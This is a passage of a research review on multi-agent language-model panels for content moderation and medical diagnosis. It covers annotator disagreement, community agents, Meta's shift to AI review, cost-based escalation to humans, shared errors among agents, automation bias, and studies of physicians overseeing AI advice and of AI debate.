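| He and colleagues, F1 on text with pictures | 70 | 84 | Nothing; the lone arbiter also had past cases |
| Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, balanced accuracy | 77.4 | 86.0 | Wikipedia pages about the group |
| Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, macro F1 | 74.5 | 81.5 | Instructions tailored to each expert |

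None of the four comparisons includes a vote over an equal number of independent answers, a method that has done very well against debate on other tasks. Mixing base models could help here. Kath and colleagues describe research in which some models consistently flagged too little abuse, while others, trained on human ratings to be cautious, flagged too much.

Real moderation is also harder than these tests. Huang points out that researchers usually give a model one rule and ask whether a post breaks it. Facebook's rules run to tens of thousands of words, and a moderator first has to work out which ones apply. A panel that judges posts one at a time also misses patterns across an account's posts. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews appeals against Meta's decisions, raises the problem of popular accounts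 that repeatedly spread hateful content.

### When the labellers disagree

All these scores depend on human labels, and people disagree most about the subtle cases that researchers build panels to judge. Suppose five annotators read a post in which a man uses an old slur for gay men about himself and his friends. Three call it hateful and two don't, so the dataset records it as hateful. A panel that clears the post gets no credit, just as if it had cleared a death threat that all five called hateful.

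The label itself is shaky. If 60 per cent of all moderators would call this post hateful, the formula for a majority of five gives

M(5, 0.6) = 0.683,

so another five annotators would reverse the label almost one time in three. Now take a test of 1,000 posts, 200 of them as contested as this one and the other 800 clear. A perfect panel, one that always gave the view of most moderators, would on average score

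(800 + 200 × 0.683) / 1,000 = 93.7 per cent.

Improving the panel could not raise that average, because the remaining errors come from the choice of annotators. A one-point lead over a rival could disappear if different people labelled the posts.

Sun and colleagues removed the contested posts, but researchers can keep them along with the individual votes. They could then report accuracy separately for unanimous and split posts, and check whether a panel is less certain about the split ones. A panel that is 99 per cent sure the slur is hateful has misjudged the case, even though its answer matches the label.

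Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues go further and treat each annotator's label as correct for that annotator. This makes sense for a personal filter, which can hide the post from the three people who mind it and show it to the other two. But this approach can't settle whether a post should stay on the platform. If a stranger publishes someone's address, a filter on that person's own screen doesn't protect them, because other people can still read the post.

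It also matters who the two dissenters are. If they are the only gay annotators, the majority has outvoted the people most likely to know how gay men use the word.

### Can an agent stand for a community?

A community agent is meant to supply that missing knowledge. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak argue that moderators from outside a group often miss coded insults against it. Platforms also struggle to recruit people from every group, and reading abuse about themselves all day exhausts those people. An agent is available for every post, and it can be useful without representing anyone perfectly if its output includes history that the moderator would have overlooked.

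The argument against having an agent speak for a community is that nobody in the community chose the agent, wrote its instructions or can dismiss it. Communities also disagree among themselves. Boicel (2024), in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, gives the example of The Slants, an Asian American rock band that went to the US Supreme Court for the right to register its name, a slur, as a trademark. The band won, and many Asian American organisations objected. An agent that speaks for "Asians" would have to side with the band, side with the organisations or report that they disagree.

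Language models may also represent minority opinions poorly. Huang warns that they learn the views most common in their training text, which for a small group may be the views of outsiders. Wikipedia pages can correct factual errors, but they are a weak guide to how people currently feel about a word.

In the tests, consulting the agent brought the system closer to the judgement of the people who labelled the texts, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Those results can't show whether a "Muslim agent" represents Muslims. To find that out, researchers would have to ask a varied sample of Muslims about the same texts and see how often the agent's view fell within the range of theirs.

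Until someone does that, a platform should treat these agents as a way to look up context, and shouldn't tell users that it has consulted the community. It is somewhat more reasonable to say that PRISM's ghost agent represents someone, because it learns from one person's decisions and that person can correct it.

### Good reasons or fewer errors?

Huang argues that accuracy is the wrong measure for hard cases. A case may be hard because its facts depend on context, because the rule is vague or conflicts with another, or because applying the rule literally would defeat its purpose. Reasonable people, including judges, disagree about the answers in such cases. The US Supreme Court decided 43 free-speech cases in the twenty years to June 2024. At least one justice dissented in 26, and seven were decided five to four.

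When a case has no agreed answer, a platform can't justify its decision by showing that it is correct. It also has no democratic mandate for its power over speech. People may still accept its decisions as legitimate if it gives them good reasons, lets them take part and allows them to appeal. The great majority of cases are easy, and for these Huang still wants decisions to be accurate, quick and open.

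By this standard, a panel's arguments for and against a post could be useful material for an explanation. But the user can't take part in a debate between agents. The defender in a courtroom panel argues for a user who has no chance to explain, for example, that the picture was a joke between friends. Asking the user one question before ruling would probably do more for the panel's legitimacy than adding another round of debate.

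Error rates determine how many people a platform wrongs. If a platform makes ten million decisions a day, each percentage point of error means 100,000 wrong ones. Many of the people affected will never appeal. A well-written explanation does little for someone whose post was removed but broke no rule. It does even less for someone targeted by a threat that the system left up, because they may never learn that the system reviewed it.

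Huang's approach also depends on first sorting the hard cases from the easy ones accurately. The panel that saw nothing wrong with the "dishwasher" meme treated a hard case as easy, so under this approach nobody would have received reasons or a hearing.

The reply is convincing for posts on which nearly everyone agrees. Most posts are of this kind, so a platform that neglected its error rate would treat a great many people unfairly. But an error count means little for the post that split the annotators three to two, and Huang's questions about reasons and appeals are better suited to it.

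Huang also asks who suffers from the errors, which a single accuracy figure does not show. A system that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would still be worrying if most of its mistakes affected one minority. In the community-agent study, the system caught 80 per cent of the hateful texts about Black people but only 68 per cent of those about Asians.

### What platforms leave to language models

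Huang expected language models to be too slow and costly for easy cases, and less capable than experts in hard ones. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has nevertheless begun replacing human reviewers with them. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from June, based on four people with knowledge of the plans. Language models had taken over about half of the review requests that would have gone to people, and Meta planned to cut human review of some kinds of content by more than 90 per cent by the end of the year. People still usually handled appeals.

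Some of the coverage misreported these figures. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents a share of the work on some content as a share of the staff. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) notes that the change covers advertisements as well as posts.

Meta first used Google's Gemini for this work and then switched to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026). Later versions will be harder to keep up to date, because slang and rules change and Meta, with fewer moderators, will have fewer new human decisions to train them on.

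In November, several Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the systems handle nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts that break no rule. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that one employee described "skeleton teams" of reviewers, some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people. Another said it had become much harder to reach someone at the company who could help with a difficult case.

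Meta replied that its newer systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and find 10 per cent more violations, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Both accounts could be true, because an average over all posts can improve while decisions in smaller languages get worse. The 13 per cent is also hard to interpret without the human error rate. If reviewers got 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the AI would get 8.7 wrong. On contested posts, the number of mistakes also depends on whose judgement Meta treats as correct.

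These reports describe language models reviewing posts, and none mentions agents that debate. There appears to be no public evidence that any large platform uses a debating panel on live posts. Kath and colleagues, whose survey covers both industry practice and research, mention panels with a prosecutor, a defender and a judge only as research. A platform could be using one without saying so, but cost is a reason to doubt it. Meta is making this change partly to save money, and a panel like Aetheria needs six model calls for every post.

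## When should a panel hand a case to a person?

Disagreement among a panel's agents points to harder cases, and a common proposal is to have a person review those cases. But agents can also agree on the same mistake, so a hospital or platform that reviews only disputed cases can miss most of its panel's errors. It needs other criteria for calling in a person, and should do so more readily when a mistake would do more harm.

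*Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar proposal for two models that read diagnostic images. The models often disagreed over subtle findings, such as a slightly enlarged heart that one saw and the other missed. The researchers suggest that radiologists look at these cases first. When both models were wrong, the patient typically had several findings at once. If both make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to mark the case for review.

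### Disagreement over verdicts and over reasons

Wawer and Chudziak, two researchers at Warsaw University of Technology, worked out the proposal in detail for content moderation in a 2026 workshop paper, *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*. They gave posts to five agents that all ran on the model DeepSeek-V3, and told each to concentrate on harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each agent wrote out its reasoning and voted to keep or remove the post without reading the others' answers.

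Software then compared the agents' votes and converted each agent's reasoning into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have similar lists. The average similarity between the lists shows how far the agents discussed the same points. These two measurements divide the posts into four groups. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) proposed a different action for each group, and *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested the groups on 1,000 posts.

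| Agents' reasoning | Agents' verdicts | Posts | Annotators' disagreement, from 0 to 1 | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 | Decide, and keep the different explanations |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 | Decide automatically |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 | Look for more context |
| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 | Ask a person |

The researchers care most about the last group. One post in it complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything "we" had built. The agents identified much the same features, including degrading language and a political complaint. Those focused on harm and community norms voted to remove the post, while those focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it. Wawer and Chudziak take this pattern as a possible sign of a conflict between values, which a better model could not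 settle. When the agents' reasoning also differs, they may instead have interpreted the post differently.

The evidence for separating these two kinds of dispute is weak. The workshop paper used 600 posts from a public hate speech collection that keeps each annotator's rating. The researchers had predicted four levels of human disagreement but found only two, at about 0.40 for posts the agents agreed on and 0.77 for posts they disputed. The difference between the two disputed groups could be due to chance.

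*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* reused this set-up. The method flagged 84.5 per cent of the posts that annotators disagreed on most, but only 40.1 per cent of the posts it flagged were of this kind, which implies that it flagged about 420 of the 600. Its F1 score was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for flagging every post.

*Knowing When to Escalate* is a better test. The researchers switched to GPT-5.4-Nano, set their thresholds on separate posts and compared the method with six others. The method's signal had a correlation of 0.41 with human disagreement. It identified the most contested quarter of posts with an F1 of 0.59, against 0.50 for the votes alone and about 0.40 for flagging everything. A classifier trained on examples of human disagreement scored 0.56.

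None of the three papers measures whether the panel was wrong. Suppose every annotator calls a post hateful and all five agents vote to keep it. Because the annotators agreed, the method is scored as correct for not flagging the post, even though the panel made a clear mistake. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that annotators may also disagree because a post lacks context or some annotators were careless.

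### What a mistake costs

A platform should pay for a review when the expected cost of leaving the panel's answer alone is higher. If p is the probability that the answer is wrong, C the cost of that mistake and R the cost of a review, a perfect reviewer is worth calling when

p × C > R, or in other words p > R / C.

*Unveiling* (Gebrekidan, 2026), a report based on interviews with eleven TikTok workers in London, puts their pay at £23,000 to £25,000 a year. At one review a minute for eight hours, or 480 a day, that is a little under 25p per review. The other costs in this table are invented.

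| Panel's possible mistake | Cost of a review | Cost of the mistake | Call a person if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a spam post up | £0.25 | £1 | 25% |
| Takes a suicide threat for a joke | £5 | £500,000 | 0.001% |
| Takes a heart attack for heartburn | £50 | £200,000 | 0.025% |

The platform should let the panel handle spam unless the panel is very unsure. For the other two kinds of case, the thresholds are too low for anyone to realistically show that a panel's error rate is below them. To show that a panel mistakes a heart attack for heartburn in fewer than 1 in 4,000 suspected cases, a hospital would need about 12,000 checked cases without a single such error. In practice, a person should therefore see every case of these two kinds.

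The harm a mistake causes depends on the panel's answer as well as the topic. A false alarm about a heart attack leads to unnecessary tests, but a missed heart attack may be fatal. A hospital could therefore call a doctor when even one agent suspects a heart attack, rather than waiting for a majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tested such adjustments using 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, such as checking facts and code. Setting the number of votes required according to how serious each error would be reduced losses by about 13 per cent compared with a majority vote. Also accounting for the models' shared errors brought the reduction to 16 per cent.

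A single vote protects people less when agents make the same errors. In the earlier model, five agents are each right 80 per cent of the time. If they were independent, all five would miss 0.03 per cent of heart attacks. If they shared one answer in half of the cases, that would rise to 10 per cent.

The simple rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong with probability q, a review is worthwhile only when (p − q) × C > R. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated fallible reviewers with environmental data. The system alone was right in 92.7 per cent of cases. Reviewers who were right 95 per cent of the time raised accuracy to 93.6 per cent, but reviewers who were right 90 per cent of the time lowered it to 91.3 per cent.

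When there is a queue, each case sent for review also delays the others. Platforms commonly use two thresholds, as *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes. Software removes posts above the upper one, leaves up posts below the lower one and sends the rest to people. The paper argues that borderline posts are not always the best use of a reviewer's time. For example, mild swearing may always be borderline without doing much harm. Advertisements for second-hand goods are usually harmless but occasionally offer a weapon, so they could deserve more of the reviewers' attention.

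### When every agent makes the same mistake

The five-agent model shows what happens when disagreement is the only trigger. Suppose each case is a yes-or-no question, so agents that are wrong all give the same wrong answer. They can disagree only in the half of cases that they answer independently, which makes the share of disputed cases

0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵) = 0.336.

The agents are unanimously wrong in 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2⁵, or 10.0 per cent, of cases. The majority is wrong in 12.9 per cent of cases, so 78 per cent of its wrong decisions are unanimous.

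| A million cases a day | Cases | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents disagree | 336,000 | 28,800 | 9% |
| Agents agree | 664,000 | 100,160 | 15% |

The disputed cases would require 700 people, each doing 480 reviews a day. Even if those people never made a mistake, they would correct 28,800 errors a day and leave more than 100,000 uncorrected. The number of people needed depends heavily on how fast they work. The moderators Gebrekidan interviewed initially had a target of 1,000 videos a day, which would reduce the team to 336. Their later target of 172 an hour left about 21 seconds for each video. Former YouTube moderators reported reviewing 100 to 300 items a day, according to Gizmodo's *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day*. At that pace, the same cases would require 1,120 to 3,360 people.

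In this model, an agreed answer is more likely to be wrong than a disputed one, because agents disagree only when they have answered independently. Sending disputes to a person works better with real panels, since a hard case tends to cause both disagreement and mistakes. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three different LLMs graded about 1,000 short answers. They disagreed on 155, and their combined grade was wrong on 156. A person who reviewed every dispute could have corrected 67 of these errors, a much better result than in the model. But all three LLMs had agreed on the wrong grade in the other 89 cases, so most of the errors would have remained.

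Debate makes the problem worse by removing disagreement before anyone can act on it. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 4,158 multiple-choice questions in eight subjects. They disagreed on 1,963 at the start but were unanimous on 4,020 by the last round, and 586 of those unanimous answers were wrong. The models had initially disagreed on 469 of those 586 questions, so a person reviewing every initial disagreement would have seen four-fifths of these errors, while a person reviewing only the disagreements left at the end would have seen none. A panel should therefore record its agents' votes before they confer, though sending every initial disagreement to a person would have meant reviewing 47 per cent of the questions in this test.

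### Getting agents to differ

Panels with several base models might produce fewer unanimous errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept one with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

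Choosing models from different families reduces only the second term. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, the measured correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Here too, the models' accuracy matters more than their variety.

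Larger mixed panels contain more dissent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models with multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, and the majority was right on 84.3 per cent of questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so in about nine in ten of the majority's errors, a dissenting model had the correct answer. Reviewing every dissent would have caught nearly all the errors. But with 15 models, at least one will often dissent from a correct majority too, and some of the correct dissenters may have guessed correctly by luck.

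Designers can also instruct the agents to take different views, though whether that helps seems to depend on the kind of question. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, the method's F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.50 when all five agents had identical instructions, and it no longer did better than measuring how much the agents' reasoning differed. For posts, then, assigned perspectives produce a useful signal. If the verdict changes when an agent puts free expression before harm, people who rank those values differently may well disagree about the post too.

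Instructions alone help much less with questions of fact. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a medical system that draws eight answers from one small model and, if they differ, fetches documents and tries again. On one set of exam questions, all eight answers agreed on the first try in 746 cases, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set for experts, 79 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of the 746.

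Documents that supported other answers had more effect. They overturned 12.0 per cent of the wrong answers and 3.6 per cent of the correct ones, even without the devil's-advocate instruction. That is about 12 wrong answers and 23 correct ones, so most of the overturned answers had been right. An overturned answer was still about two and a half times as likely to have been wrong as unanimous answers in general, so it is a fair reason to call a doctor. The documents did not change the other 88 wrong answers.

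An agent's objection is a weaker signal when its role requires it to object. In a courtroom-style panel, the prosecutor agent is instructed to look for guilt in every post, so its accusation means less than the same accusation from an agent without that instruction.

### Confidence, checked against outcomes

A panel's confidence is useful only if someone has compared it with how often the panel is right. Wang, Xie and colleagues had each agent give a probability for every possible answer, then averaged the probabilities. They used questions with known answers to set a threshold so that the answers above it would include the correct one about 95 per cent of the time. The system acts on an answer if it is the only one that passes, and gives a person the shortlist if several do.

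This method flagged 81.9 per cent of the unanimous errors that remained after the debate, and 31.9 per cent of the correct unanimous answers. Flagging every case in which the leading answer averaged below 95 per cent did about as well, catching 79.4 per cent of the errors and 26.8 per cent of the correct answers. The results varied greatly between subjects. In health, the method flagged 88 per cent of the wrong unanimous answers but also 69 per cent of the correct ones. About 111 of the 402 unanimous health answers were not flagged, and 8 of those were wrong. In mathematics, the method flagged only 4 of 35 errors.

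Wang, Wang and Yang calibrated a different score, based on whether a unanimous answer survived contrary evidence and whether the reasons behind it supported one another. Their system could then answer 55 per cent of the unanimous exam questions, with an error rate of 9.0 per cent instead of 13.4, and a clinician would have to answer the rest. When the researchers combined two medical exams to set one threshold, the method could not certify any answers, because the exams had different error rates. A hospital would need to set the threshold using its own patients and check it again when its patient population changes.

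When agents agree, the similarity of their reasons can also mean different things in the two fields. In the medical test, unanimous answers were slightly more likely to be correct when the agents gave similar reasons. In moderation, annotators disagreed more about posts the agents had agreed on for similar reasons than about posts they had agreed on for different reasons, though only 41 posts had agreement for similar reasons.

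Other measures of confidence are less well tested. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that models reason at greater length about moderation choices that people also find difficult, and suggests using long reasoning to flag cases for human review. The study covered only one kind of choice. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) calibrated judge agents so that a case moves from a cheap model to a stronger one when confidence is low. On one difficult set, the method guaranteed over 80 per cent agreement with people while deciding almost 80 per cent of cases. That could leave fewer cases for people to review.

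### Triggers that don't depend on the agents

The surest way to catch a unanimous error is to call a person for reasons unrelated to the agents' views. A platform or hospital can list types of case that always go to a person. Under the rules in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, a case that carries a high risk or a legal duty goes to a person even when the agents agree. Gebrekidan reports that separate trust and safety workers at TikTok deal with users at risk of suicide or self-harm.

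*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) recommends that people review every message that a model labels urgent or an emergency, even if two models agree. The models were more reliable when both recommended self-care, and the paper suggests that a future system might accept those answers automatically, subject to audit. But the test included only 26 emergencies, so a system that caught all of them could still be missing about one emergency in nine.

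The list should also name things that a nurse or simple software can recognise, such as chest pain in an adult. A rule that sends "heart attacks" to a doctor will miss a patient if the panel mistakes their heart attack for heartburn.

For everything else, random audits can show how often unanimous answers are wrong. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) treats disagreement between models as a useful way to choose cases for review, but warns that agreement "cannot close a case" because both models may make the same error or lack the same source. In the five-agent model, one reviewer checking 480 random unanimous cases a day would find about 72 errors and could estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. The reviewer would correct only those 72 errors, but the platform could use a pattern among them to identify what to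 fix.

Catching rare, serious errors requires auditing more of the riskiest cases. If one unanimous answer in 4,000 missed a heart attack, an audit of 480 answers a day would find no such error on almost nine days out of ten. Audits also take staff time from ordinary reviews. *QUEST* (2021) explored this trade-off by simulating moderation queues and choosing posts to check based on their type, number of views and classifier score.

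Meta has used audits on its automated systems. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. It turned off the systems that made too many errors while it improved them, required more confidence before removing posts, and sometimes added further layers of review. It says these and other steps halved mistakes in the United States. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent, partly because of this work. Meta also lets language models remove posts from the review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rule. Those posts particularly need random audits, since reviewers would not otherwise see them.

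The people affected can also find errors if they have the right to demand a review. Suppose that in the five-agent model, one person in ten complains when a unanimous answer is wrong and one in a hundred when it is right. There would be about 15,700 reviews a day, enough work for 33 reviewers. Nearly two-thirds of these reviews would uncover a mistake, compared with only 9 per cent of reviews of disputed cases. The complaint rates are invented, but a complaint can be a good signal because the person often knows something the agents don't, such as what a joke meant.

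This right still needs staff to handle requests. Dupré reports that Meta answered its employees' recent criticism partly by pointing out that users can appeal, but that one insider told the *Guardian* that certain teams they tried to contact no longer existed. Patients often can't tell that a diagnosis is wrong, so a clinic that uses a panel could tell each patient it sends home which symptoms to watch for, and let them ask for a doctor without explaining why the panel was wrong.

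## Can human reviewers catch a panel's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but in experiments they also accept many wrong answers and overrule some right ones. Most of these experiments tested doctors reading one model's advice, so the evidence is indirect for panels and even more indirect for moderators.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight works only if the overseer can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls their own actions and wants to reduce the risk.

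Suppose the panel had decided that the man with fluid in his lungs had ARDS, and a doctor had to review its answer. She would need to know that a brain injury can fill the lungs with fluid, and have time to think about it. She would also need the original notes, because the panel's summary might barely mention the haemorrhage. The hospital would have to let her change the diagnosis without penalising her. If it counted every overruling as a delay and never counted wrong approvals, she would soon learn to approve the panel's answers.

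Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a reviewer whose objections everyone ignores. They also count attention as part of self-control. If a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, telling people to concentrate won't fix the problem.

Moderators are especially short of time. The TikTok workers Gebrekidan interviewed had about 21 seconds for each video. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a moderator could read about 84 words in that time, which is enough for a verdict and a sentence or two of reasons, but not a debate.

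### The case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents and concluded that most of them require people to oversee algorithms in ways they can't. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can get around by having someone click "approve". Others stress that officials are free to disagree with the machine, but officials often use that freedom badly. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

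Seven of the documents call for "meaningful" oversight, usually by someone who understands how the system reached its answer. Green replies that in several experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. It is also odd for an agency to buy an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

Green's second objection is that a human check makes a bad system look acceptable. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that both the algorithm and the human check work, and to get public approval before using either.

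Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but they point to operators who caught automated errors and to research on what helped them. Green also accepts that better design could improve review. They disagree about what to do in the meantime, and I think Green has the stronger position. A hospital that relies on a reviewer to make a panel safe should have to show that the reviewer can do it.

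Green's evidence applies only partly to these panels. Much of it concerns predictions about future behaviour, which a judge can't check when making a decision, whereas a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can often order a test. Green also argues that even perfect review would lend legitimacy to an unjust system. This is a more serious worry for moderation than for diagnosis, because a platform's rule may be unfair, and a reviewer who makes sure the panel applies it accurately would then only make the unfair treatment more consistent.

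### What doctors do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite having reason to doubt it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions.

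NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the AI's suggestions. Doctors given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those given the altered advice. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the adjusted difference was 14 points. Both groups received good advice in three of the six cases, so if the harm was confined to the other three, it averaged about 28 points in those cases.

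Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, that the trial included no untrained doctors, so it doesn't show that the course was useless. Sánchez also describes a larger effect among 27 radiologists who graded mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the right grade 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Real screening software makes far fewer mistakes, and no patient depended on these readings, so effects of this size are unlikely in a clinic.

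Reviewers can also miss problems that a system fails to flag. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. Similarly, a doctor could overlook a disease that a panel never mentions, even one they would have thought of on their own.

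When researchers presented the same wrong advice as coming from either an AI or a human expert, it harmed doctors' accuracy about equally. A panel combines both influences, since its output comes from a machine but reads like the view of several specialists. An obvious thing to test is whether doctors defer to a panel more than to a single model.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. In a randomised trial, pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the help of AI. They corrected 477 of their own mistakes and lost accuracy in only 32 cases, or 0.6 per cent. This differs from the other experiments partly because trials with planted errors measure how often doctors accept wrong advice, while the pathology figure also depends on how rarely the advice was wrong. If a system is wrong about 2 patients in 100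 and doctors accept half of its errors, 1 patient in 100 gets a wrong diagnosis that the reviewer should have stopped. Pathologists could also look at the tissue themselves, which makes a suggestion about it easier to check than an argument about a patient they have never met.

### A doctor signs off AMIE's advice

Google's AMIE, the chatbot that interviewed clinic patients while a physician watched, also has a version whose work physicians review later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes this version, which is designed to take a patient's history and withhold personal medical advice until a physician has approved it.

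This version has several agents, which divide the work rather than debate. One interviews the patient, first broadly and then with questions that distinguish between the most likely diagnoses. A second checks every reply before the patient sees it and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice. When one patient asked whether they could have cancer, AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. A third agent then writes a clinical note and drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps.

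The physician reads these on a screen the researchers call a "clinician cockpit", next to the full transcript of the interview. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times by text, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. Physicians with a median of 12 years' experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and other physicians graded the results.

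AMIE covered 64 per cent of the warning signs listed for each case, while the two human groups covered 40 and 52 per cent. The reviewers sent AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases. Reviewing took them about 40 per cent less time than a whole text consultation had taken doctors in an earlier study. After review, graders rated the overall quality favourably in 68 per cent of AMIE's cases, 35 per cent of the doctors' cases, and 43 per cent of the cases handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

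The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in 4 cases, made it worse in 13 and left it about as good in 43. The same reviewers improved more of the human interviewers' diagnoses, 12 of the young doctors' and 10 of the other group's. Graders also thought the reviewers had failed to edit AMIE's message appropriately in 43 per cent of cases.

Vedadi and colleagues suggest that part of this is regression to the mean, since a good diagnosis has more room to get worse than a poor one. The reviewers also had no special training and couldn't contact the patient. But they did useful work that a diagnosis score doesn't measure. They consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, and they often recommended more urgent care. In one case, AMIE left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely, a mistake that a reviewer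 could find only by reading the transcript.

The study provides good evidence that physicians can review an AI interview without watching it live, but much weaker evidence that their review makes the diagnosis safer. The high approval rate doesn't help show that it does, because a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have a rate of 100 per cent.

### Does seeing the argument help?

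In research on AI debate, the judge usually sees both sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. People who judged the debates were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had only the question. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent.

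Comparing debate with a single adviser is more relevant to panels. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human judges were right 84 per cent of the time after two people who knew the text debated, and 74 per cent of the time after one such person argued for a single answer, which was wrong in half of the cases. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar advantage for debate when people used AI advisers to judge disputed claims about COVID-19, a task much closer to moderation.

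Judges who hear a debate don't always do better than judges working alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker models as judges. Debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks. A doctor reviewing a panel normally has the same notes as the agents, so debate is less likely to help her.

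In the experiments, one of the two debaters also always defends the right answer. If every agent on a panel has missed the disease, their debate gives the doctor two wrong diagnoses to choose between.

A panel that reports only its consensus is like the single adviser, and the reasons it gives may make its answer harder for reviewers to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that cites medical sources for its answers. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions about skin disease, first unaided and then again after reading the AI's answer and judging whether its sources supported it. Overall, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

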